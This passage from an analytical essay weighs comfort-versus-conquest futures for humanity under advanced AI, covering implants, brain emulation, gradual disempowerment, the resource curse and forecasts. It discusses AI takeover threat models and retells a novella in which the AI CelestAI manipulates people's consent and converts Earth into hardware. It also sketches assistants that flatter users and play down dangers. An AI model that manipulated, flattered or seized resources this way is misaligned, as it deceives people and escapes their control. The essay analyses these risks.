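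A competitor that uses AI alone has no such limit. A slower team of a person and an AI can still win if the person improves the team's work, as happened for a while in chess. After losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov played another grandmaster in 1998 in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that working well with the machine mattered more than being a strong player.

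Chess programs then kept improving, and a human partner now rarely adds anything. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over each move, almost all top-level games end in draws. People working with computers were stronger than computers alone for perhaps ten to fifteen years. Chess has fixed rules and a clear way to win, so this advantage might last longer in work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

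Studies of other tasks show a similar pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the pair 69 per cent. People who are better than the AI at a task can tell when to trust it, but those who are worse tend to overrule it when it is right.

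In a 2024 trial in *JAMA Network Open*, fifty American physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had it must often have asked it the wrong questions or rejected its answers. Training could help them, but if doctors learn to defer to an AI that diagnoses better than they do, the team will only do as well as the AI alone.

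Most of these experiments used AI systems far weaker than those of late 2026, so the person is probably the stronger partner in fewer tasks now. Vaccaro and colleagues did find more promising results for creating text and images than for making decisions. Ball adds that people have tacit knowledge, which they use but can't write down, and which an AI might be able to get only through them. This could keep people useful for some time, but an AI that learned this knowledge from its human partner would then need the partner less.

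People would also remain useful because they set the goals. Only patients can decide what they want from treatment, however well a machine diagnoses their illness. This reason for keeping people involved holds whatever their skill, but only if they have the power to insist.

### Who controls the machine part?

Arbaugh's experience shows how much a user depends on the maker of an implant. A few weeks after his operation, most of the threads that carry the electrodes slipped out of his brain tissue, and his control of the cursor deteriorated. Neuralink's engineers restored it by rewriting the software that interprets the signals. Neither Arbaugh nor another company could have made the repair.

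Other patients have lost that support. More than 350 people received a retinal implant from the American company Second Sight, which gave them limited artificial vision. Around 2020 the company came close to bankruptcy and stopped supporting the device, so some users went blind again when their implants failed. In Australia, Rita Leggett had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. Surgeons removed it after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, although she had come to regard it as part of herself and wanted to keep it.

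These companies failed their users by running out of money. A prosperous company could have more influence over its users, because its updates could change what the machine part suggests. Altman writes that phones already "control us and tell us what to do when", and that he finds it very hard to resist the algorithms behind them. He presents this as a sign that the merger has begun. If he is right, the people in its earliest form are not clearly in charge of it.

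An off switch would help only if people could use it without losing too much. Someone whose job requires the speed of a merged mind would lose it by switching off, much as a student who quits TikTok alone loses touch with classmates who still use it. The user's own skills may also have faded by then. But the company could switch the service off for everyone, or threaten to.

Laws and design could reduce dependence on the maker. Ball favours strong property rights over personal computing tools and stronger legal protection for data about what goes on in a person's mind. Users might also own the hardware, run the AI on it without a connection to the maker, and have a right to independent repairs. But none of these measures would let users follow what a much faster machine part is doing. If it made 1,000 decisions a day, checking each for one minute would take almost 17 hours. Users would have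 to check a sample and trust the rest, as people must with an AI that isn't connected to their brain.

Altman's hope of ending the conflict between species has the same problem. He argues that peace comes from members of the team caring about one another, but an electrode does not make an AI care about anyone. An AI that reliably cared about people would be safe without the electrode, and one with hostile aims would be more dangerous inside a person's head than outside it.

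Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that humanity would disappear even if the merger succeeded. The objection is most convincing for uploads, who would have no human bodies. People who wear headsets or carry implants would still be human by any ordinary definition.

### Would uploads escape the bottleneck?

An upload has no slow biological step, because its whole mind runs on a computer. If it thought five times as fast as a person, the five days of decisions in the 100-day project would take one day, and the limit would rise from 20 times to 100 times.

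Nobody is close to making a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside a brain, from a simulation, which only reproduces the behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was gone.

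Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring and a record of how its neurons behave. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once, and the best recording of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, captured roughly half. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

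Brain emulation has come furthest in fruit flies. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because its connections never change. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and amateurs soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replies that "we have not uploaded flies". The virtual fly playing Beat Saber had been trained on one track of the game and hardly used what it saw. A wiring map shows how many connections join two neurons, but not how strong each connection is or how long signals take.

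A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as Eon's model. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of natural speed. They had to guess the wiring from a coarse scan and used far fewer connections than a real brain has. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that the first human emulation could optimistically arrive in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but might take 20 to 50 years longer.

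Uploads might not be very fast either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a detailed emulation would need about 20,000 advanced chips and could run at one to five times human speed. The chips must exchange results every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and the calculations alone take about 11 microseconds per round. Each round can last 20 microseconds at five times human speed but only 10 at ten times, which is too short.

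Running such an upload would cost about $40,000 an hour, or at least $8,000 for each hour of work it did, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. These are the essay's rough estimates, made with help from the AI model Claude, and chips designed for the purpose might do much better. But the same chips could run more than a thousand copies of an AI system, so uploads would still have to compete with AI for hardware.

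Timing is a bigger problem for the defensive case. The essay predicts human-level AI within twenty years and probably within ten, well before anyone could scan and run a human brain. AI could then speed up the research, but preparing tissue, growing neurons for experiments and testing the method on mice would still take at least six months and probably more than a year. People would have to rely on AI that had already overtaken them to build the technology meant to keep them level with it. The essay acknowledges that this technology could come first if governments agreed to halt AI development for long enough. In that case, though, the halt would provide most of the protection.

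Anyone who took this route would also risk not surviving it. Known methods that can resolve the connections between neurons require cutting the brain into thin slices, which kills the original. The uploaded copy could pass every test on its first day and still become a different person within a year. To keep learning as the original would, it needs the right rules for how connections change over hours and days, and researchers understand those rules poorly. Drugs, hormones and small genetic differences can all affect learning and mood, so a copy with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone on a drug long-term.

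The philosopher David Chalmers argues that people would have the best chance of surviving if machines replaced their brains one small part at a time while they stayed awake. No current technology can do this, and it would require replacement parts that behave exactly like living neurons. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not be copies of any one person.

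How much a copy's imperfections matter depends on who is supposed to keep pace. A society might be content if minds with human values remained influential, whether or not any particular person survived being scanned, though competition among copies could change those values. An imperfect copy is much worse for an individual. Friends could check its memories and compare its character with that of the person they knew, but even a perfect match would not show whether that person had survived.

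## Could a comfortable population be displaced later?

Machines, or the people who own them, could later displace a comfortable population because nobody powerful would need it any more. In that case, the Lotus-Eater path would be the first stage of the World-Eater path. If merging does not keep people level with AI, most may end up living on work they neither do nor understand, even if they agreed to every step. Whoever controlled the machines could then take these people's land, energy or political rights without losing any labour, taxes or soldiers.

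### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without a coup or any AI system that seeks power. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and cooperative. The paper suggests that this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people underrate it because every society so far has needed people.

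They call the loss of influence "relative" if people grow richer while their share of wealth and power shrinks. It becomes "absolute" if people can no longer secure basic necessities.

American workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. People earn money by making things for one another, so companies have to make what people want. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and most people would have little to spend unless somebody gave them an income. Employers can copy a trained AI system immediately and pay no payroll tax on it, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Young people may also stop preparing for jobs they expect to vanish, which would leave employers with fewer skilled applicants and a stronger reason to automate.

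People might see little warning of displacement in their wages. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. In the worst case, companies that run machines outbid households for land, energy and raw materials. Drugs for pleasant moods and virtual worlds full of AI characters could be abundant in the same economy, so a household might easily afford them while struggling to pay the rent.

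States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing conscripts built schools and extended the vote, and Kulveit and colleagues think that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less reason to make such concessions. It could reach that position by buying one useful system after another, without a sudden seizure of power. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and elections would continue. But politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean, and citizens might need AI to understand the answers.

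Culture has also depended on people to carry it, so a belief that ruins the people who hold it usually disappears with them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if its human followers fared badly.

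Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless case in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their articles entered the data companies use to train new models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

### How one loss leads to another

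Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy or culture moves the problem to the state. If wages disappeared, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who live on government payments no longer fund the government, so they have the least influence over it when they depend on it most. Likewise, a state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they think.

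Influence can also spread in harmful directions. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with far larger profits. People who rely on AI friends may vote for parties that want to give AI systems more authority. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its instructions would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

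The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He considers this the baseline outcome even if developers learn to make AI do what they want, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. His conclusion is much stronger than the mechanism supports. The mechanism explains why the pressure to look after people would weaken, but it doesn't show that anyone would want to harm them.

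### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work, and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses them as a model for what AI might do. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than countries with more varied economies. A government that taxes its citizens' work gains from good schools and fair courts, while one that sells oil needs only enough of these to export it. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies with labour-replacing AI to lose their reasons to invest in people in the same way.

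Oil states differ enormously, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and both were desperately poor when their long-serving autocrats took over in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

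Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970, during a rebellion in the south, and rapidly expanded public services. Comfort can therefore come after coercion as well as before it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from rulers with advanced AI, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make a revolt hopeless. A ruler who no longer feared revolt could also withdraw the benefits.

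Norway escaped the curse without any such threat. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each inhabitant. Norway already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite research showing that countries with fairly strong democracies generally avoided the political damage that oil caused elsewhere. This is encouraging for democracies that develop AI. But only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, so the government still needs Norwegians to work. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show whether good institutions would last if citizens contributed nothing.

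AI could be worse than oil in several respects. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs human soldiers and clerks, whom AI could replace.

The economist Paul Krugman calls the resource curse a "familiar though controversial proposition". Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the claim that oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing. His objection mostly does not affect Drago and Laine's political argument, which is about what governments gain from their citizens.

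They also propose checking their prediction by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In the average rich country, that share was 11.5 per cent in 2022. If it climbed towards the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would be losing one of their main reasons to care whether people prosper.

### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in the early 1980s, and people who write about AI still do. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reports that the United States had 21.5 million horses and mules in 1900, 26.5 million in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88 per cent from 1915. The number kept rising for years after 1908, when Ford began selling the Model T, which helped to replace the animals. Someone looking at the count in 1915 would have had no more reason for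 alarm than a worker in Korinek and Suh's model whose wages were rising.

The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023) puts the current number of horses at 6.65 million, about a quarter of the peak. The number had fallen much lower and then recovered because people enjoyed riding, so the current figure understates how far the population fell after horses lost their economic use. The counts are also hard to compare, because the peak includes mules and later government surveys missed many horses kept for pleasure. Kilby reports that the Department of Agriculture counted 3.75 million horses and related animals in 2002, while the American Horse Council estimated 9.2 million horses a year later.

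Slaughter explains only part of the decline in farm horses and mules. According to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), the number killed for animal food in inspected plants was equal to 6 per cent of the number that disappeared from American farms in 1940, and 49 per cent in 1956. Many of the others probably died of old age after their owners stopped breeding replacements. A human population could also shrink without violence if raising children became too expensive or people lost interest in it.

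Horses never owned the farms they worked, and could not vote or strike. The analogy therefore fits only people who have already lost their property and political rights. For them, the recovery in horse numbers is not very reassuring, since it depended entirely on what the owners happened to enjoy.

### One AI on both paths

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 novella by a writer known as Iceman, a single AI pursues both comfort and conquest. According to TV Tropes' plot summary, the toy company Hasbro commissions a My Little Pony online game. Hanna, who runs the game studio, builds an AI called CelestAI to manage the game and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI invents a way to upload players into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies.

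Hanna's rules forbid CelestAI to upload anyone without consent, but the consent need not be informed. CelestAI wins over David, a lonely young man, by dwelling on his failures with women. It gets Lars, a businessman, drunk before asking for his consent. Lars spends a miserable month as a pony, then asks CelestAI to alter his mind so that he enjoys the life. He realises too late that CelestAI arranged the month to make him ask.

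As more people leave, essential workers disappear and life outside the game gets worse, which gives everyone else another reason to follow. The last man on Earth refuses until he dies. CelestAI then turns the planet into computing hardware and sends out probes to do the same to other stars and galaxies. It absorbs aliens who meet its programmed definition of "human" and destroys those who do not.

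CelestAI conquers for the comfort of the people inside, because more hardware lets it satisfy their values more fully and for longer. They don't have to want the conquest or even know about it. The consent rule protects a holdout's body for a lifetime, but it doesn't protect the surrounding world or the creatures that Hanna's definition left out.

The uploaded humans keep their comfort only because CelestAI's goal still includes them. If CelestAI had dropped that goal once it controlled the hardware, they could have done nothing. The story shows that the two paths are compatible, but it is poor evidence of how likely such a future is, because the plot relies on an AI that can persuade almost anybody of almost anything.

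### Could people live on their investments?

Hanson hopes that people whom machines outcompete can live on their savings. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of uploads, he compares them with retired people, who do little work but own a great deal. Younger workers rarely rob retirees, partly because the laws that protect pensions also protect everyone else's contracts. Machines that traded with one another might respect human property for the same reason.

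Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, adds to this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, competition between copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Humans would also have superhuman AI to invest for them.

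Investments would protect people better against some shortages than others. Suppose the economy grows by 30 per cent a year, and a family earns the same return but spends enough that its wealth grows by only 25 per cent. After thirty years, the family is about 800 times richer and the economy about 2,600 times larger. The family can buy far more of whatever machines produce cheaply. But if land prices have kept pace with the economy, it can afford less than a third as much land as at the start. A family that already owned its home would be safer, unless taxes on the home rose with its value. People who began with no savings would have no investments to grow and would depend on the state.

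The comparison with retired people has a weakness too. Workers protect pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves and often have retired parents, whereas no machine expects to become human. People living on investments would also lose far more from a single confiscation than workers would, because they could not earn the money back.

Legal rights have failed before when a stronger party wanted what those rights protected. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. American courts went on enforcing contracts between settlers, so a legal system can keep working for its most powerful members while it fails others. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sioux were owed compensation, but they never got the land back.

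Davidson mainly doubts that everyone would lose power. He cannot see how the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would lose it if their AI systems were truthful and did what they asked. He guesses that, in those conditions, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. This is a good objection to the claim that no human would remain in charge, but it offers little reassurance to a comfortable population, which would be as dependent on a few dozen owners as on the machines. Davidson accepts that the process could concentrate power in this way, even if nobody set out to seize it.

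### Would it cost anything to leave people the Earth?

Once machines had spread through the solar system, Earth would be such a small part of their resources that even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough to save them. If the machines relied on property rights among themselves, driving humans off the planet might weaken that system, which would be worth far more to them than the land.

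In 2024, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the argument that machines would spare the Earth because it receives so little of the Sun's light. He compared the Earth's share of sunlight to about $77 out of a $170 billion fortune, and noted that a man that rich does not hand $77 to anyone who asks. Some billionaires do give away large sums, so the comparison doesn't show that machines or their owners would refuse. But the United States took the Black Hills from the Lakota, even though they were a tiny part of the country and it would have given up little by sparing them.

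Machines might also fill the Earth before they left it. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the planet absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If energy use on Earth grew 30 per cent a year, it would match the energy absorbed from the Sun in about 33 years. Reactors producing that much power would overheat the planet, and solar panels would cover it. To avoid this, machines would have to move most of their industry into space well before then, when building on Earth would probably still be easier.

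If they did spare the planet, its inhabitants would be like people on a nature reserve. They might live very well, and some holdouts would be content with that. But they would keep the Earth only as long as their neighbours chose to leave it alone.

### Would people resist in time?

A gradual process gives people time to notice it, and Davidson thinks they could respond much better once it has begun, with AI to help them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that leads people to resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects countries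 to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI.

Resistance seems likely if incomes fall suddenly, as Drago and Laine fear. It is less likely if people grow richer while their influence shrinks. The textile workers rebelled because they were losing their livelihoods, and a population with ample money and entertainment would have no such obvious grievance. Differences between countries could help by showing some of them what others had lost, but only if the cautious countries remained strong enough to withstand selection for faster growth.

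Davidson himself sketches how people might fail to respond, and he found the scenario more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, customers come to prefer AI assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who want the truth can still buy truthful assistants, but they distrust the technology and start fewer AI companies, so wealth passes to those who worry less. Each side dismisses the other's assistants as biased.

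Even people who did object might do so too late. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed them to write scripts. Workers who waited until machines had replaced them would have to rely on votes, property or the goodwill of the machines' owners.

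## Which path is more likely?

The Lotus-Eater path is more likely to come first, because its early steps need only products that people already buy. A company can sell comfort to millions without defeating anybody, while a conqueror has to overcome rivals, governments and anyone else who resists. It is much harder to predict whether a comfortable population would keep its comfort. It could later lose everything to whoever controls the machines, so the first path may not determine the final outcome.

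None of the published forecasts discussed here directly compares the two paths, but forecasters have estimated several conditions that would favour one or the other.

### Five conditions and a decision tree

A sudden jump in AI capability makes the World-Eater path more likely, because the leader can act before rivals copy its methods or governments respond. If progress is slow, the Lotus-Eater path is more likely, because rivals have time to catch up and customers can get used to each product before the next one arrives.

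Who controls AI matters for a similar reason. If one company or state has far better AI than everyone else, nobody may be able to stop it from using that advantage. Groups with AI of similar strength can restrain one another and have more reason to compete for customers than for territory.

If attacking takes few resources, that favours the World-Eater path even without a clear leader. A small aggressive group could then ruin a large comfortable one, and a state that expected an attack would gain by striking first. Defence that takes few resources protects both holdouts and people who spend their days in virtual worlds.

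An economy that still needs people's work and taxes favours the Lotus-Eater path. Once the economy no longer needs them, gradual disempowerment makes a later conquest easier.

If superhuman AI comes before workable uploads, the strongest agents will be AI systems or their owners, which favours the World-Eater path in the long run. If uploads come first, some merged people may be strong enough to protect the rest, or may crowd them out by copying themselves.

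```
Does superhuman AI arrive abruptly?
├─ Yes → Do only a few people control it?
│        ├─ Yes → World-Eater path
│        └─ No  → Is attack cheaper than defence?
│                 ├─ Yes → World-Eater path
│                 └─ No  → Continue as for a slow arrival
└─ No  → Does the economy still need people?
         ├─ Yes → Lotus-Eater path, which people can still leave
         └─ No  → Did workable uploads come before superhuman AI?
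                  ├─ Yes → Lotus-Eater path, which uploads
                  │        might protect or end
                  └─ No  → Lotus-Eater path first, then perhaps
                           the World-Eater path
```

In each case, one ending is more likely but not certain. A company with an overwhelming lead might leave everyone else alone, and a few people could gain control slowly by buying up their rivals.

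Suppose a company automates its AI research in 2028, and within six months its systems are far ahead of all others. A handful of executives decide whose orders the systems follow. This branch reaches the World-Eater path after two questions. Most people would still have jobs, because employers would not have had time to replace them. But those jobs would not protect them for long if AI could soon do the work of soldiers and officials.

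Suppose AI improves steadily for twenty-five years and dozens of companies sell it. Families acquire AI companions and delegates, and one occupation after another disappears until most people live on dividends or state payments. Nobody has managed to upload a person. In this branch, the population ends up comfortable, but no human can keep up with the machines. The population's future then depends on the goals of the machines or their owners, and on whether any laws or defences still restrain them.

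### How abruptly might superhuman AI arrive?

In November, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they might make ten years of progress in six months without extra chips. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that this would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

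Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that such a feedback loop would last long. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate greatly afterwards. Both regard even the lower figure as high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In April 2025, he and a colleague told Patel that human-level AI would take another three decades, so he has also moved towards an earlier date.

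In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports a shorter estimate from Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The estimate does not cover whether it would do so.

Larger groups expect a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per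 cent of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

As of June 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033 among about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. The site uses a different definition, which may explain part of the gap. A late date doesn't imply a slow arrival, since AI could improve gradually until 2045 and then improve sharply within a year.

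Economists expect society to change slowly even if AI advances quickly. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent a year in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. That is below the average of about 4 per cent during the post-war boom. AI experts expected 5.3 per cent. An economy growing by 3.5 per cent a year doubles in about twenty years, compared with less than three years at 30 per cent. If the economists are right, owners of machines would take much longer to outgrow everyone else. But the economists may be wrong, because no past economy has had machines that could replace nearly all its workers.

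### Estimates of the other four conditions

Forecasts of who will control AI are unstable. As of November 2025, 59 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) gave a 33 per cent chance of a singleton. When the question had 54 forecasters, the figure was 50 per cent, with a range from 17 to 74. In 2024, only 32 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate*, and they gave a 7 per cent chance that one AI company would dominate the world economy at that point after AGI. The two forecasts are compatible because a singleton could also be a state or an international body.

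In a later LEAP survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two, currently China and Russia. An authoritarian government is far from a World-Eater, but courts and voters constrain it less than they constrain a democracy.

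The same survey gives a rough indication of whether attackers will have the advantage. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Fraud is a poor guide to war, though, and losses can rise even while defences improve.

In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen compares the problem with fire, which is much easier to start than to defend against. The United States controls fire with building codes, materials and alarms, and spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. Defence can therefore work even when attack is easy, provided a whole society pays for it. Nielsen worries that superintelligence could discover new weapons faster than institutions can put defences in place.

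Employment forecasts suggest that people would lose much, but not all, of their economic importance. Forecasters on Metaculus expect 39.7 per cent of American adults to have jobs five years after human-level AI arrives, compared with around 60 per cent in recent years. Only 28 people had answered by July 2026, and their range ran from 55.6 per cent down to 17.7 per cent, a level at which most families would have no earner.

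Forecasts also point to more of the early Lotus-Eater path. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), LEAP's experts expect the share of adults who use AI for companionship to rise from 6 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030 and 30 per cent by 2040. In the spring 2026 survey, 68.4 per cent of experts and 50.9 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. These figures suggest widespread use and some harm, but far short of absorption.

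Forecasters agree most about uploads. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 people give a 1 per cent chance that brain emulation will be the first method to produce human-level digital intelligence. On the same site, the median date for the first full emulation of a human brain is November 2073, forty years after the median for general AI. AI might shorten the wait, but probably not enough for uploading to happen within five years of AGI. The 76 forecasters who answered *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, posted by the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024), also give that a 1 per cent chance.

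One reason for this order is that research on uploads could help AI developers long before it produces an upload. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain's workings well before they can copy a whole brain. Developers could then build those parts into AI systems that resemble no particular person.

### How much the speed estimate matters

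Suppose an abrupt arrival leads straight to the World-Eater path 70 per cent of the time, a slow arrival never does, and the Lotus-Eater path comes first in every other case. If the chance of an abrupt arrival is 20 per cent, humanity goes straight to the World-Eater path 14 per cent of the time, and the Lotus-Eater path comes first the other 86 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, those figures are 35 and 65 per cent.

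The long-run result could be the reverse. If half of the comfortable populations later lost their land or rights, the World-Eater path would prevail in 57 per cent of futures on the lower estimate and about 68 per cent on the higher one. The 70 per cent and the half are only illustrations, and no survey supports them. Erdil's estimate stops at 2029, so the chance of an abrupt arrival at any date must be at least as high and is probably higher. If that chance were above about 71 per cent, the World-Eater path would also be more likely to come first.

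### The closest published forecast

Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* sketches five possible futures without giving probabilities. The Metaculus question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks people to divide 100 per cent among the five. The table shows how 230 forecasters divided it in July 2025.

| World | What happens | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls and AI changes fairly little | 11.8% |
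| Futurama | AI is a powerful tool that mostly improves life | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | AI is a powerful tool that mostly makes life worse | 24.7% |
| Singularia | AI surpasses people and treats them well | 20% |
| Paperclipalypse | AI surpasses people and destroys them | 16.5% |

The five worlds differ in how powerful AI becomes and how well people fare, and the two paths differ in consent and direction. People absorbed in virtual worlds could live in Futurama or Singularia, or in AI-Dystopia if observers thought their lives had got worse. A human dictator with loyal machines would fit AI-Dystopia, and a hostile AI would fit Paperclipalypse. Adding up rows therefore doesn't give a probability for either path. Aaronson and Barak note that humanity could move from one world to another, as it would if people lived comfortably at first and were later displaced.

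By autumn 2025, the same Metaculus question had 245 forecasters and slightly more probability on Futurama and AI-Dystopia. The 16.5 per cent for Paperclipalypse is hard to reconcile with another Metaculus forecast, in which 168 people give a 1 per cent chance that humans will be extinct five years after human-level AI. The two questions cover different periods and attract different people. Forecasters also have little reason to forecast extinction carefully, because no one could score their answers if it happened.

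### Outcomes that the pair leaves out

AI could succeed humanity without any merger. In George Eliot's 1879 chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race", a character speculates that machines might learn to reproduce and then do better without human minds, as Bakewell recounts in *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*. Kokotajlo similarly expects AI systems with the wrong aims to be "running the show" in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. If these systems took power by force, they would be World-Eaters, but hardly anyone would have merged with them. Succession could also be peaceful, if people handed over their institutions to AI and gradually stopped having children.

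LEAP's estimates of catastrophe cover only part of this outcome. The median expert gives a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2 per cent if it is slow. These figures exclude a takeover in which machines don't kill many people, but include a pandemic that a terrorist starts using AI.

Governments might instead enforce a halt. The median LEAP expert gives a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not meet the survey's definition, because Anthropic had already released the models. But restricting one product is much easier than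 stopping research everywhere.

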